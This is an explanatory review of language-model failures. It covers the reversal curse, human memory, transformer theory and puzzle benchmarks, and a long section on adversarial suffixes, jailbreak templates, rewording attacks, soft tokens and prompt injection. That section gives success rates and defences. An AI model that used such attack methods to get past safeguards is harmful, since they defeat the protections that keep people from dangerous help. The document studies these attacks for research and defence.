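A person who knows that Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies" presumably stores this as one fact and can recall it in either direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested whether the same is true of models that had learned to reverse facts. They recorded each model's internal activity just before it answered, and compared the activity for a fact with that for its reverse and for other facts. The activity for a fact and the activity for its reverse were far apart. In the left-to-right model, a simple classifier also couldn't tell whether a difference in activity was between a fact and its reverse or between two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions separately.

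The distances are fairly weak evidence for this. The model is about to write B in one case and A in the other, so its activity should differ even if both answers come from the same stored fact. The classifier is better evidence, but it could detect only linear patterns, and Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge that a more complicated link between the two directions might exist.

If the entries are separate, a repaired model has simply learned twice as many facts. Wang and Sun make this objection to most repairs, which in their view avoid the problem because the two directions never become one piece of knowledge. For someone who only needs right answers, this matters little. It matters more if the model has to correct a fact later, since updating one direction could leave the old answer in the other. (What a successful repair proves about the cause of a failure is a separate question.)

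### Forwards and backwards in human memory

Human memory is symmetrical for some material but not all. People who study pairs of unrelated words, such as "candle" and "river", can often recall the first word from the second about as well as the second from the first. The psychologists Solomon Asch and Sheldon Ebenholtz proposed in 1962 that associations in memory are symmetrical in general.

Long sequences are harder for people to reverse. Most people can recite the alphabet quickly but are slow to say it backwards, and the same goes for poems. Berglund and colleagues cite several studies in which people found it harder to recall lists backwards. In one, changing the visual layout of the material affected backward recall but not forward recall, which suggests that the two may depend on different processes. They also cite research in which other primates often failed to reverse an association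 they had learned in one order.

A fact about a composer is more like a word pair than like the alphabet. Someone studying a word pair sees both words at once and can rehearse them in either order, whereas a language model learns only to predict later text from earlier text. This may be why people are better at recalling such facts in reverse. The difference resembles that between a model having a fact in its context and having it in its weights.

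Nobody appears to have tested people on the invented celebrities, so there is no human score to compare with GPT-3's 0%. Some people would surely forget who composed "Abyssal Melodies" after reading 30 sentences about Uriah Hawthorne, but most of those who forgot would probably recognise his name in a list. GPT-3 gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no order effect in people as stark as this.

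People sometimes use the same workaround as the reasoning model. When asked which letter comes before q, many start at l or m and recite forwards until they reach it.

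## Adversarial suffixes: strings that make a model misbehave

An *adversarial suffix* is a string, often meaningless to people, added to the end of a prompt to make a language model give a wrong answer or break its rules. An automated search finds the string. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) showed that such strings could make chat models answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. One string could work on many requests, and strings found using open models also worked on commercial chatbots.

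Larger models are not reliably harder to fool with adversarial suffixes unless their developers train them to resist attacks. Longer reasoning helps against several other kinds of attack when the rules are clear, but researchers have hardly tested it against suffixes.

### Size alone

Researchers usually measure an attack by its *attack success rate*, the percentage of inputs the model gets wrong under attack, out of those it gets right without one. Suppose a spam filter sorts 950 of 1,000 emails correctly, and adding suffixes makes it misclassify 190 of those 950. The attack success rate is 190/950, or 20%. The other 50 emails don't count, because the filter's errors on them show a lack of ability rather than a weakness to attack. For a chat model, the equivalent is the percentage of harmful requests it answers under attack, out of those it normally refuses.

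*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested adversarial suffixes on two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. Most of the tasks had two possible answers, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. One task asked which of two words was longer and told the model to ignore everything after the second word. The attack added ten tokens to the end of each text.

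The effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% for the smallest Pythia model to less than 20% for the largest. On spam, attack success was higher for a model with 6.7 billion weights than for one with 124 million. On the task of comparing two words, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted attacks somewhat better on film reviews but not on spam.

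Every model sorted at least 98% of emails correctly without an attack, so the spam result doesn't show that larger models were bad at the task. They had little room to improve on the smallest models except in resisting attacks.

Larger models did steadily better on only one task, refusing harmful requests. Howe and colleagues think this is because the Qwen2.5 models in that test, unlike the others, had been through safety training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports another irregular result. Among models that score other models' answers, the version with 3 billion weights was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.

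### Training on attacked examples

The standard defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack their own model, add the attacked texts to its training data with the correct answers, and repeat. When Howe and colleagues did this, attack success on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size.

Larger models learned more from each attacked example, so they needed fewer rounds to become as resistant as smaller ones. But each round took more computation on a larger model, and the total was higher. Larger models kept whatever advantage they had at the start of this training, but it didn't grow.

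The training carried over only partly to attacks of a different form. Howe and colleagues trained models against strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings placed elsewhere. When the string came nine-tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their resistance, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. Resistance therefore depended partly on where the strings had appeared in training, though less so in larger models.

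Howe and colleagues then asked who gains if both sides spend more. Let *D* be the computation spent on adversarial training, and let *A* be the computation an attacker needs to reach a success rate of 2%. For spam, the results for each model lay roughly on a straight line when both axes were logarithmic, which means that

*A* = *c* × *D*<sup>*s*</sup>,

where *s* is the slope of the line and *c* sets its height. With a slope of 1, doubling the defence would force the attacker to double the attack. The slope was below 1 for every model, so the attacker could keep up by spending proportionally less. To take an invented value, if *s* were 0.5, doubling *D* would multiply *A* by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41. A defender who spent 100 times as much would make the attacker spend only 10 times as much.

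Defenders may gain an advantage from *c*, which rose with model size. Suppose the defender uses 10,000 units of compute and the slope is still 0.5. If *c* is 1, the attacker needs 100 units. If a much larger model has a *c* of 200, the attacker needs 20,000, more than the defender used. Howe and colleagues suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model could take more compute than defending it, even though the slope for any one model still favours the attacker.

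This is a long extrapolation from models of up to 12 billion weights on one task. The point where attacker and defender use equal compute also matters less than it seems to, because a defender trains the model once, while this kind of attacker needs more compute for each new text. But the slope was worse for the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training, as it does for most developers.

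### Safety training aimed at other attacks

Commercial models go through several kinds of training after next-token prediction, and these can affect resistance to suffixes in opposite directions. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared suffixes with two kinds of attack that people can read. In one, a standard template, such as a role-playing scenario, surrounds the harmful request. In the other, a second language model keeps rewording the request. These are the shares of 200 harmful requests that each model answered within ten steps of the attack:

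| Model | Suffixes | Rewording | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3, after imitating good answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3, after learning from preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
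| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models resisted suffixes better than smaller ones, but they were hardly any better at resisting the readable attacks. The benefit of size may be smaller than it looks in the table, because the figures appear to include requests that a model would have answered without any attack. In tests by Howe and colleagues, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 55.6% of harmful questions before any attack, while the version with 14 billion weights refused 98.1%.

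Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that reaching a 50% success rate with suffixes took 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model as on the smallest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many weights, so running it takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the increase therefore comes from running a bigger model, and only a little from the model being harder to attack.

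Tulu 3 is useful because its developers released the model after each stage of training. The last stage, which is similar to reasoning training, barely changed how often suffixes succeeded (54% against 52%) but made templates much more successful. This is only one model, with 8 billion weights, but the results give no sign that such training protects against suffixes as a side effect.

The most surprising result is in the last two rows, where extra safety training made suffixes almost twice as successful against Qwen3-4B. The training used attacks written in ordinary language, and it reduced the success of reworded requests from 98% to 75%. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that strings found by automated search look nothing like the attacks in the training data. That explains why the training didn't protect the model against suffixes, but not why it made the model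 more vulnerable to them.

### When more reasoning helps

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested whether the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini are harder to attack when they reason for longer. They gave the models no training against the attacks and changed only the amount of reasoning, so the results don't measure the effect of reasoning training.

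In the simplest tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore marked text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. For a given strength of attack, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most settings when a model read web pages containing instructions to output a particular word.

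Adding a little reasoning sometimes made the model easier to attack. When the attacker wanted the model to give the right answer multiplied by seven, the attack failed if the model did almost no reasoning, succeeded more often if it did a little, and succeeded less often if it did a lot. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning the model couldn't work out what the attacker wanted.

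These tasks have clear rules, and anyone can check whether the model followed them. The results were different for requests to help with harmful activities. An attacking program reworded each request until the model answered, and it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. The rewording often removed the harmful purpose. For example, a request for help hiding something dangerous might become a general question about online privacy, which a model may reasonably answer. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame the model less than the grading, which counted such answers as successful attacks. This is plausible, but it also means the test shows little about whether reasoning helps when a rule leaves room for argument.

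Human testers had more trouble getting o1-preview to break its content rules when it reasoned for longer. Forty people tried at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between were all close to 16, and each average is based on only 20 successful prompts, so the increase may not be steady.

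None of these attacks used the kind of suffix that Howe and colleagues studied. The closest used *soft tokens*, in which the attacker directly sets the embeddings (the numbers that represent tokens), something ordinary users can't do. Soft tokens should be at least as powerful as suffixes, because an attacker could choose the embedding of any real token. More reasoning helped the model resist in almost every task, but when the size of the numbers wasn't limited, a few soft tokens were enough to succeed nearly every time. Even when the researchers kept the numbers to a normal size, enough soft tokens still worked at the longest reasoning they tested.

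This result suggests that reasoning may also help against suffixes, since it helped against a stronger attack. But it doesn't show how often a real suffix would work on o1-preview at any level of reasoning.

### When it doesn't

More reasoning also helps smaller open models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of them with reasoning budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of the stray instructions hidden in a document at the smallest budget and about 75% at the largest. This was another task with a clear rule, since the prompt had told the model to ignore them. Reasoning made little difference with harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of them at every budget.

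Wu and colleagues also found a disadvantage of long reasoning when an attacker can read it. If each token has at least a probability *p* of revealing something forbidden, the chance that it appears somewhere in *L* tokens is at least

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

If an event has an independent probability of 0.0001 at each token, the chance that it happens at least once is 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. In tests on one model with 14 billion weights, the share of chains of thought free of the injected content fell from about 90% to below 20%.

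How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the prompt contains a password, the model has leaked it as soon as the password appears in its chain of thought. If the attacker wants the model to send an email, mentioning that instruction in the reasoning does no harm unless the model also sends the email. The measure excludes the final response, so it counts both cases as failures.

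On a more realistic task, a recent model gained much less from reasoning than o1 did. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra went from low to high reasoning effort, the success rate of injected instructions fell from 19.4% to 17.6% for a single try and from 48.4% to 43.6% within ten tries.

Other studies compare reasoning models with ordinary ones, so they cannot separate the effects of training from those of reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, pressured nine reasoning models over several turns of conversation. Most held to their answers significantly better than ordinary models, but misleading suggestions worked on all of them. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), the attack was a single true, readable sentence. All five reasoning-oriented models were easier to mislead on medical questions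 than their ordinary counterparts.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) proposes an explanation for this uneven record. Reasoning protects a model by helping it follow an instruction, such as one to ignore certain text, but the model first has to make sense of its input. An input unlike anything in its training may be too garbled for the instruction to have any effect, however long the model reasons. Reasoning should therefore help most in models that already have some resistance to the attack.

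They tested this on models that read images and text, using pictures with small changes chosen to mislead. They compared three related models that had received no training, some training or a lot of training on such pictures. An instruction to ignore any text in the picture made the most resistant model much harder to attack. It did almost nothing for the middle one and seemed to make the least resistant one easier to attack. In another model, longer reasoning brought little benefit until the researchers trained the part that reads images to resist altered pictures, after which it helped significantly.

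The hypothesis also fits OpenAI's results with images. Images altered to fool Google's Bard also fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning reduced this only to 39%. If the same holds for text, reasoning would do little to protect a model that had never trained on suffixes, because a suffix is about as far from ordinary text as a prompt can be. McDonald and colleagues did not test this, and their experiments with instructions had only two runs per condition.

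### Tests of leading models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how hard it is to get around the safeguards of leading AI systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, says AISI's testers found a *universal jailbreak* in every system they tried. A jailbreak is any method of getting a system to break its rules, and a universal one works across a range of harmful requests.

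Finding such an attack had become much harder in some systems. Two leading models were released six months apart, and an expert seeking help with biological misuse needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. The first expert could use a weakness that was already public, while the second had to invent a new method.

AISI thinks this has far more to do with the effort a company puts into its defences than with how capable its models are. Across the models in a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance (*R*² = 0.097). Companies' defences often include separate programs that monitor the conversation and block harmful output, so it can become harder to get such output from a system even if the model inside it is as vulnerable as before.

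Results from 2026 show the same unevenness. In July, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost at less than $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that produced help with cyberattacks.

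These tests don't show how vulnerable the models are to meaningless strings. A jailbreak can be a readable story, a false claim of authority or a request in an unusual language, and some of these would work on people too. A system could block every suffix and still fail AISI's test. It could also pass because a separate program rejects gibberish before it reaches the model.

There appear to be no published success rates for suffixes against the leading models of late 2026. In the open models that researchers have tested, the failure persists with scale, because larger models without adversarial training were not reliably harder to fool. Adversarial training reduces it. The effect of reasoning on suffixes themselves is an open question.

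### Go programs, pictures and people

Other AI systems are also vulnerable to strange inputs. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to play against KataGo, which is far stronger at the board game Go than any person. Their program won most of its games by using an odd strategy that led KataGo to blunder, even though human amateurs could beat the program. Letting KataGo consider more possible moves before playing, which is roughly like letting a language model reason for longer, made the attack less successful but didn't stop it.

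KataGo shows that a system can be very good at a task and still have this kind of weakness. Its case is more like the spam filters than like jailbreaks, because nobody disputes what counts as a lost game.

Size helps image-recognition models more consistently. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 of these models on pictures altered in six ways, including changes of style and overlaid coloured patterns. Attack success fell by an average of 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size and by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. The two effects overlap because the larger models also tended to have more data. Unlike most suffixes, the alterations were not designed against each model separately, so they were probably easier to resist.

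Training on the altered pictures worked much as it did for suffixes. A model trained on one kind of pattern handled new shapes but not new colours.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested six people on the patterned images. The people's accuracy stayed above 93% even when the pattern covered the picture heavily, while most of the five programs did much worse even with a faint pattern. The people and the programs chose from the same ten categories, but the people had no time limit. A visible pattern is a fair counterpart to a suffix because a person can see and disregard either one.

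Subtler changes can also influence people slightly. *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which people saw pairs of pictures with changes too small to notice easily. When asked, for example, which picture looked more like a cat, people chose slightly more often than chance the one altered to make a program classify it as a cat. The same changes can make a program label a picture incorrectly with high confidence, whereas people showed only a weak preference when forced to choose.

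Nobody seems to have tested people on the exact texts that Howe and colleagues used, but ten meaningless tokens after two words seem very unlikely to stop many people from seeing which word is longer. By that standard, the failure is clearly inhuman. The comparison favours people in one respect, because the same search can't be run on them. A search can try thousands of strings on a model, which has no memory of earlier attempts, and keep the one that works. Nobody knows whether such a search would find a string that works on a person.

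## Deep feature or neglect: how the two could be told apart

A failure may persist because of how language models work, or only because nobody has tried hard to remove it. The difference matters to anyone planning around the failure, because a neglected failure could disappear as soon as a developer decides to train against it, while one that comes from the models' design will probably still be there in next year's models.

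### Four explanations

Song and colleagues sort failures into three classes. Limitations affect particular applications, robustness problems appear when small changes to a question change the answer, and fundamental failures are "usually intrinsic to LLM architectures". They class miscounting letters, the reversal curse, poor physical common sense and weak inhibitory control as fundamental. A model with weak inhibitory control sticks to a learned pattern after the context has changed, which describes failures on altered riddles well. They list failures caused by irrelevant information twice, as a fundamental bias and as a robustness problem in maths benchmarks.

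The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws a stronger conclusion from this survey in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*. He thinks the industry should look for alternatives to language models, because close to a trillion dollars of spending hasn't fixed the problem. The spending is weak evidence either way, since most of it went to making models better in general. In Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute says that researchers have basically found the limits of transformers. That claim is hard to defend for reasoning in general, given how good current models are at mathematics, but it could still be true of particular failures. Song is more cautious in the same article, saying that scaling alone probably won't fix every failure but that language models are clearly part of the route to human-level AI.

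Another explanation is that these failures come from the training task, not the network. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* attributes the reversal curse to left-to-right prediction, and finds that models understand what it means for one relation to be the inverse of another. McCoy and colleagues likewise attribute models' trouble with unlikely answers to next-token prediction. On this view, a transformer trained on a different task would not have these failures. Song and colleagues' fundamental class combines this explanation with the architectural one. They attribute the reversal curse to training in one direction and note that BERT, also a transformer, doesn't have it.

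Few researchers argue outright that failures persist through neglect, but some have noticed signs of it. Song and colleagues observe that tool use increasingly overshadows research on models' own arithmetic, and that work on maths word problems favours general methods over fixing individual failures. In a small experiment, *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B to think step by step raised its scores on two sets of factual questions by 1.1 and 1.3 points. The same instruction did not help reasoning models with maths. The paper suggests that reasoning training had already taught the models to reason well about maths, which it rewarded, but not to reason well when recalling facts. The effect is small, but it is what one would expect if models are worse at skills that training does not reward.

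Finally, people may have the same failures, in which case the failures aren't inhuman. Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday scenarios are one example. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) offers another. It compares a model that has stored a fact but can't produce it with a person who has a name on the tip of their tongue. The paper suggests that any system may have this trouble if it learns information under one set of conditions and needs it under another, though it doesn't claim that models remember as people do.

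More than one of these explanations can be true of the same failure. For instance, the training task might cause it, while neglect explains why nobody has changed the task.

### How many steps a transformer can take

The architectural explanation has the most developed theory. A transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, one layer at a time. If one calculation needs the result of another, it has to happen in a later layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the model can take before it writes a token.

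Suppose five cups stand in a row and a prompt lists eight rearrangements, such as "swap the first and third". Working through them one at a time takes eight steps. Combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs takes three rounds, reducing eight to four, then two, then one. A list of *n* rearrangements takes about log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds, so doubling the list adds one round. Because a model has a fixed number of layers, this method fails on a long enough list.

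*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what researchers have proved about such limits. The main result for transformers that answer at once is that they can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming that the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows and that numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC<sup>0</sup> contains the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve with a fixed number of layers, using gates that include a majority gate, which checks whether most of its inputs are 1. If the precision is fixed too, as it is on real hardware, the class shrinks to AC<sup>0</sup>, whose circuits have no majority gate.

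A chain of thought removes much of this restriction. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer that writes *T* tokens before answering can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. Roughly, the model writes the output of one gate at a time and reads earlier outputs when it needs them. The proof allows fixed precision, but the list of numbers that represents each token must lengthen with the logarithm of the input length.

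They also trained small transformers on four tasks. Three of them, including combining rearrangements, are thought to require steps in sequence. On those three, the transformers needed only a few layers when they used a chain of thought, but needed a great many or failed completely when they didn't.

How much a model has to write depends on the task. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that a chain of thought adds little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input length. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can keep track of the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. These constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified transformer.

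Some kinds of scaling can also help. According to *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), adding layers in proportion to the logarithm of the input length can probably take a transformer beyond TC<sup>0</sup>, but making each layer wider can't unless the width becomes impractically large.

The theorems constrain current models less than they seem to, because they concern inputs that grow without limit. If each round of combining rearrangements took two layers, a 64-layer model could in principle combine 2<sup>32</sup> rearrangements, which is more than four billion. Most claims that a model cannot solve a problem also rely on unproved conjectures, since nobody has shown that TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Chen, Peng and Wu proved a limit in 2024 that doesn't rely on a conjecture. But Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought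 Helps and When It Hurts* that, for one 28-layer model, this limit applies only when the length of the prompt is a number with more than 10<sup>34</sup> digits.

The theorems also describe what a transformer could do with ideal weights. Training can't overcome the limits they prove, and it may not find the right weights even for a task within those limits. Counting the letters in a short word is well within them, so the theorems don't explain the errors on "strawberry".

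### Whether reasoning repairs recall

The theory suggests that written reasoning should repair failures on problems that take many steps in sequence, but help little with recalling a single fact.

Kurtulush tested this on three open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. Each model answered once with reasoning and once under a limit too short for it. Reasoning raised scores by 54 to 68 points on two sets of maths problems, but by only 0 to 4.6 points on two sets of mostly factual multiple-choice questions. Accuracy also fell as problems needed more steps when the models answered without reasoning, but stayed about the same when they reasoned.

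This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that the models had reached a theoretical limit. One of the maths sets has problems of two to eight steps, and even the smallest of the three models has 28 layers. More likely, the models had never learned to do several steps of arithmetic in one pass. The gains on factual questions were small partly because the questions were easy, and the largest model got up to 95% right without reasoning.

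Reasoning does help on harder factual questions. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) turned reasoning on and off in two Gemini models and one Qwen model. All three recalled more facts with reasoning on, but it didn't clearly help more on complicated questions than on simple ones.

To find out why, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the length mattered. The filler must have helped by giving the model more room to compute in parallel rather than by adding steps in sequence, because the model didn't choose the words and so couldn't use them to record a result.

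Most of the remaining benefit came from recalling related facts before answering. Gekhman and colleagues extracted a short list of facts from the model's reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the list in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This recovered most of the improvement. But chains of thought that contained false facts led to wrong answers more often.

Calderon and colleagues found a similar benefit when they tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could complete the original passage, and as known if it could also answer questions about the fact in both directions. The best models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of such facts. It also reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from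 9 points to 2.

Scale mainly increased the number of facts that models stored. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights to 23% in the one with 27 billion. Failures to recall stored facts became more common, partly because the larger model had more stored facts to recall.

GPT-5 did better than the tests on invented celebrities would suggest. But Wikipedia facts often appear elsewhere on the web, possibly in the other order, so GPT-5 may not have had to reverse anything. Calderon and colleagues argue that models do know these facts in both directions, because with multiple-choice options they did as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. That doesn't follow, because if a question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk club and Oasis is one of the options, the model can start from Oasis and recall the fact in the order it learned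 it.

The prediction should therefore be that reasoning can repair a failure of recall if it leads the model to a cue from which the model has learned to produce the fact. Where training never created a link between a cue and the fact, reasoning can't supply it, so the model has to find the answer another way.

### Five tests

Since the theory alone can't separate the four explanations, the case for any of them has to come from experiments. Five questions are useful:

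- Does the failure shrink as models improve in general? If it does, it may need no special repair.
- Does targeted training remove it, including on variants that the training left out? If so, neglect is a good explanation.
- Did a theory predict it? A prediction made in advance is better evidence of a deep cause than an explanation found afterwards.
- Does it disappear when researchers change one component, such as the tokenizer or the training task, and keep everything else the same?
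- Do people make the same mistake under similar conditions?

These are the answers for the seven failures:

| Failure | General improvement | Targeted training | Theory | Changing one component | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | Mostly fixes it | Mostly fixes it, unevenly across letters | Explained it afterwards | Reduces it | Possibly, on long words |
| Irrelevant sentences | Reduces it | Reduces it, with uneven transfer | No clear prediction | No clear evidence | Some do |
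| Unlikely answers | Reduces it, same pattern | No clear evidence | Predicted it | No clear evidence | Unknown |
| Altered riddles | Unreliable | No clear evidence | Partly predicted it | No clear evidence | Rarely, if the riddle is new to them |
| Car wash | Fixes it in the best models | No clear evidence | No clear prediction | No clear evidence | Often, when answering quickly |
| Reversal curse | Barely helps | Fixes it, fact by fact | Explained it afterwards | Training task: mostly fixes it | Probably much less |
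| Adversarial suffixes | Size alone is unreliable | Works on similar attacks | No clear prediction | No clear evidence | Very unlikely |

### Where the tests disagree

The reversal curse persists in larger models, which suggests that it is deep, but changing the training task mostly removes it. Both results make sense if the failure is rooted in next-token prediction rather than in transformers. It isn't wholly inherent to next-token prediction, though, because Ma and colleagues kept that task, changed only the training text, and still got about half of the reversals right. Extensive earlier research had suggested that the failure was an inherent limit of left-to-right models.

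Targeted training is also less of a cure here than it seems, because each fact needs its own treatment and a developer would have to treat nearly everything the model learns. Neglect is a poor explanation when the known repair takes this much work. It is a better explanation if the fault lies in the training task, which a developer could change for all facts at once, although Coda-Forno and colleagues suspect that even then the model stores each direction of a fact separately.

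The theory of McCoy and colleagues correctly predicted a bias against unlikely answers, and the effect of that bias is shrinking. The shrinking is consistent with the theory, which also implies that the bias matters less as a model gets better at the task. A failure can therefore have a deep cause and still become too rare for most users to notice. In such a case, the first test measures how much trouble the failure causes but gives little evidence of where it comes from.

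Errors in counting letters are the clearest evidence against the architectural explanation. Adding a small amount of training text with spelling exercises, without changing the tokens, produced most of the improvement that researchers got from a model that reads bytes. Song and colleagues nevertheless attribute these errors largely to the architecture and recommend changing it.

Adversarial suffixes show why the second test has to include unseen variants. Training on attacked examples works well against similar attacks, which suggests neglect. AISI's view that a company's effort matters far more than its models' capability also points to neglect. But an attacker can choose a form of attack that the training left out, so a model that passes all of its developer's tests may still be vulnerable.

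A repair can work without revealing what caused the failure. Letting a model run code fixes its letter counting, but the lack of a code tool isn't what made it miscount. To identify a cause, researchers also have to show that the failure returns when they undo the relevant part of the repair. Coda-Forno and colleagues showed that the reversal curse returns when they never blank out the name that the reversed question asks for. Researchers have tested few of the other failures this way.

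The result of comparing models with people can depend on which people are tested. On the car wash question, quick respondents on a survey site share the models' failure to some extent, but careful annotators mostly don't. On altered riddles, the result may depend on whether the people know the originals.

Most of the evidence on altered riddles and the car wash question comes from prompts and from comparing existing models. Nobody seems to have published results from training a model to avoid either mistake and then testing it on unseen variants. Until someone does, neglect remains a possible explanation for both.

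### River crossings with no solution

A faulty test can make a failure look persistent when it isn't. The best-known example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy fell to almost zero. Near that point the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. The paper concluded that the models might be running into fundamental barriers to reasoning.

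One of the puzzles was about actors and their agents crossing a river. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. For the larger versions, the researchers added more pairs but kept a boat that holds three people. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, point out that many of these versions have no solution. With *N* pairs and a boat for *k* people, the puzzle is solvable only if

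*k* ≥ 4 or *N* ≤ 2*k* − 1.

A three-person boat can therefore bring at most 2 × 3 − 1 = 5 pairs across. A perfect solver would have scored 100% up to five pairs and 0% from six onwards, which looks like a sudden collapse in reasoning.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model reliably solved the version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The solution is repetitive, which makes this result less impressive. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, until everyone is on the other side after 197 crossings. The hardest versions had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of pairs was therefore a poor measure of difficulty, even among the solvable versions.

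In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They say their conclusion still holds because most of the models began to fail at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. This is a fair point about those models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, the size used in the three-pair puzzle, so not all reasoning models of the time shared the failure.

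The results for the Tower of Hanoi held up better. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> − 1 moves for *N* disks, or 255 for eight. Critics suggested that the models failed because the answers were too long to write out. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks the first mistake came after about 40 moves, well within the length limit. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still failed at around eight disks. Its reasoning also got shorter near that point.

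Rare, random slips add up over a long solution, but they can't explain the whole decline. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, then at the same error rate per move it would solve 0.95<sup>255/31</sup>, or about 66%, of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but almost none of the solutions it considered with eight were right, so it must have made more errors per move as the number of disks grew.

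Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help either, so finding the method wasn't the models' only problem. The theorems about chains of thought don't explain the failure, because a transformer that writes down every move needs very little computation for each one. A transformer with the right weights could solve the puzzle, but these models' training had not produced those weights.

Both studies tested models from 2025, so their results may not apply to current models. Neither study tested people on the puzzles, and few people would write out 255 moves without a mistake.
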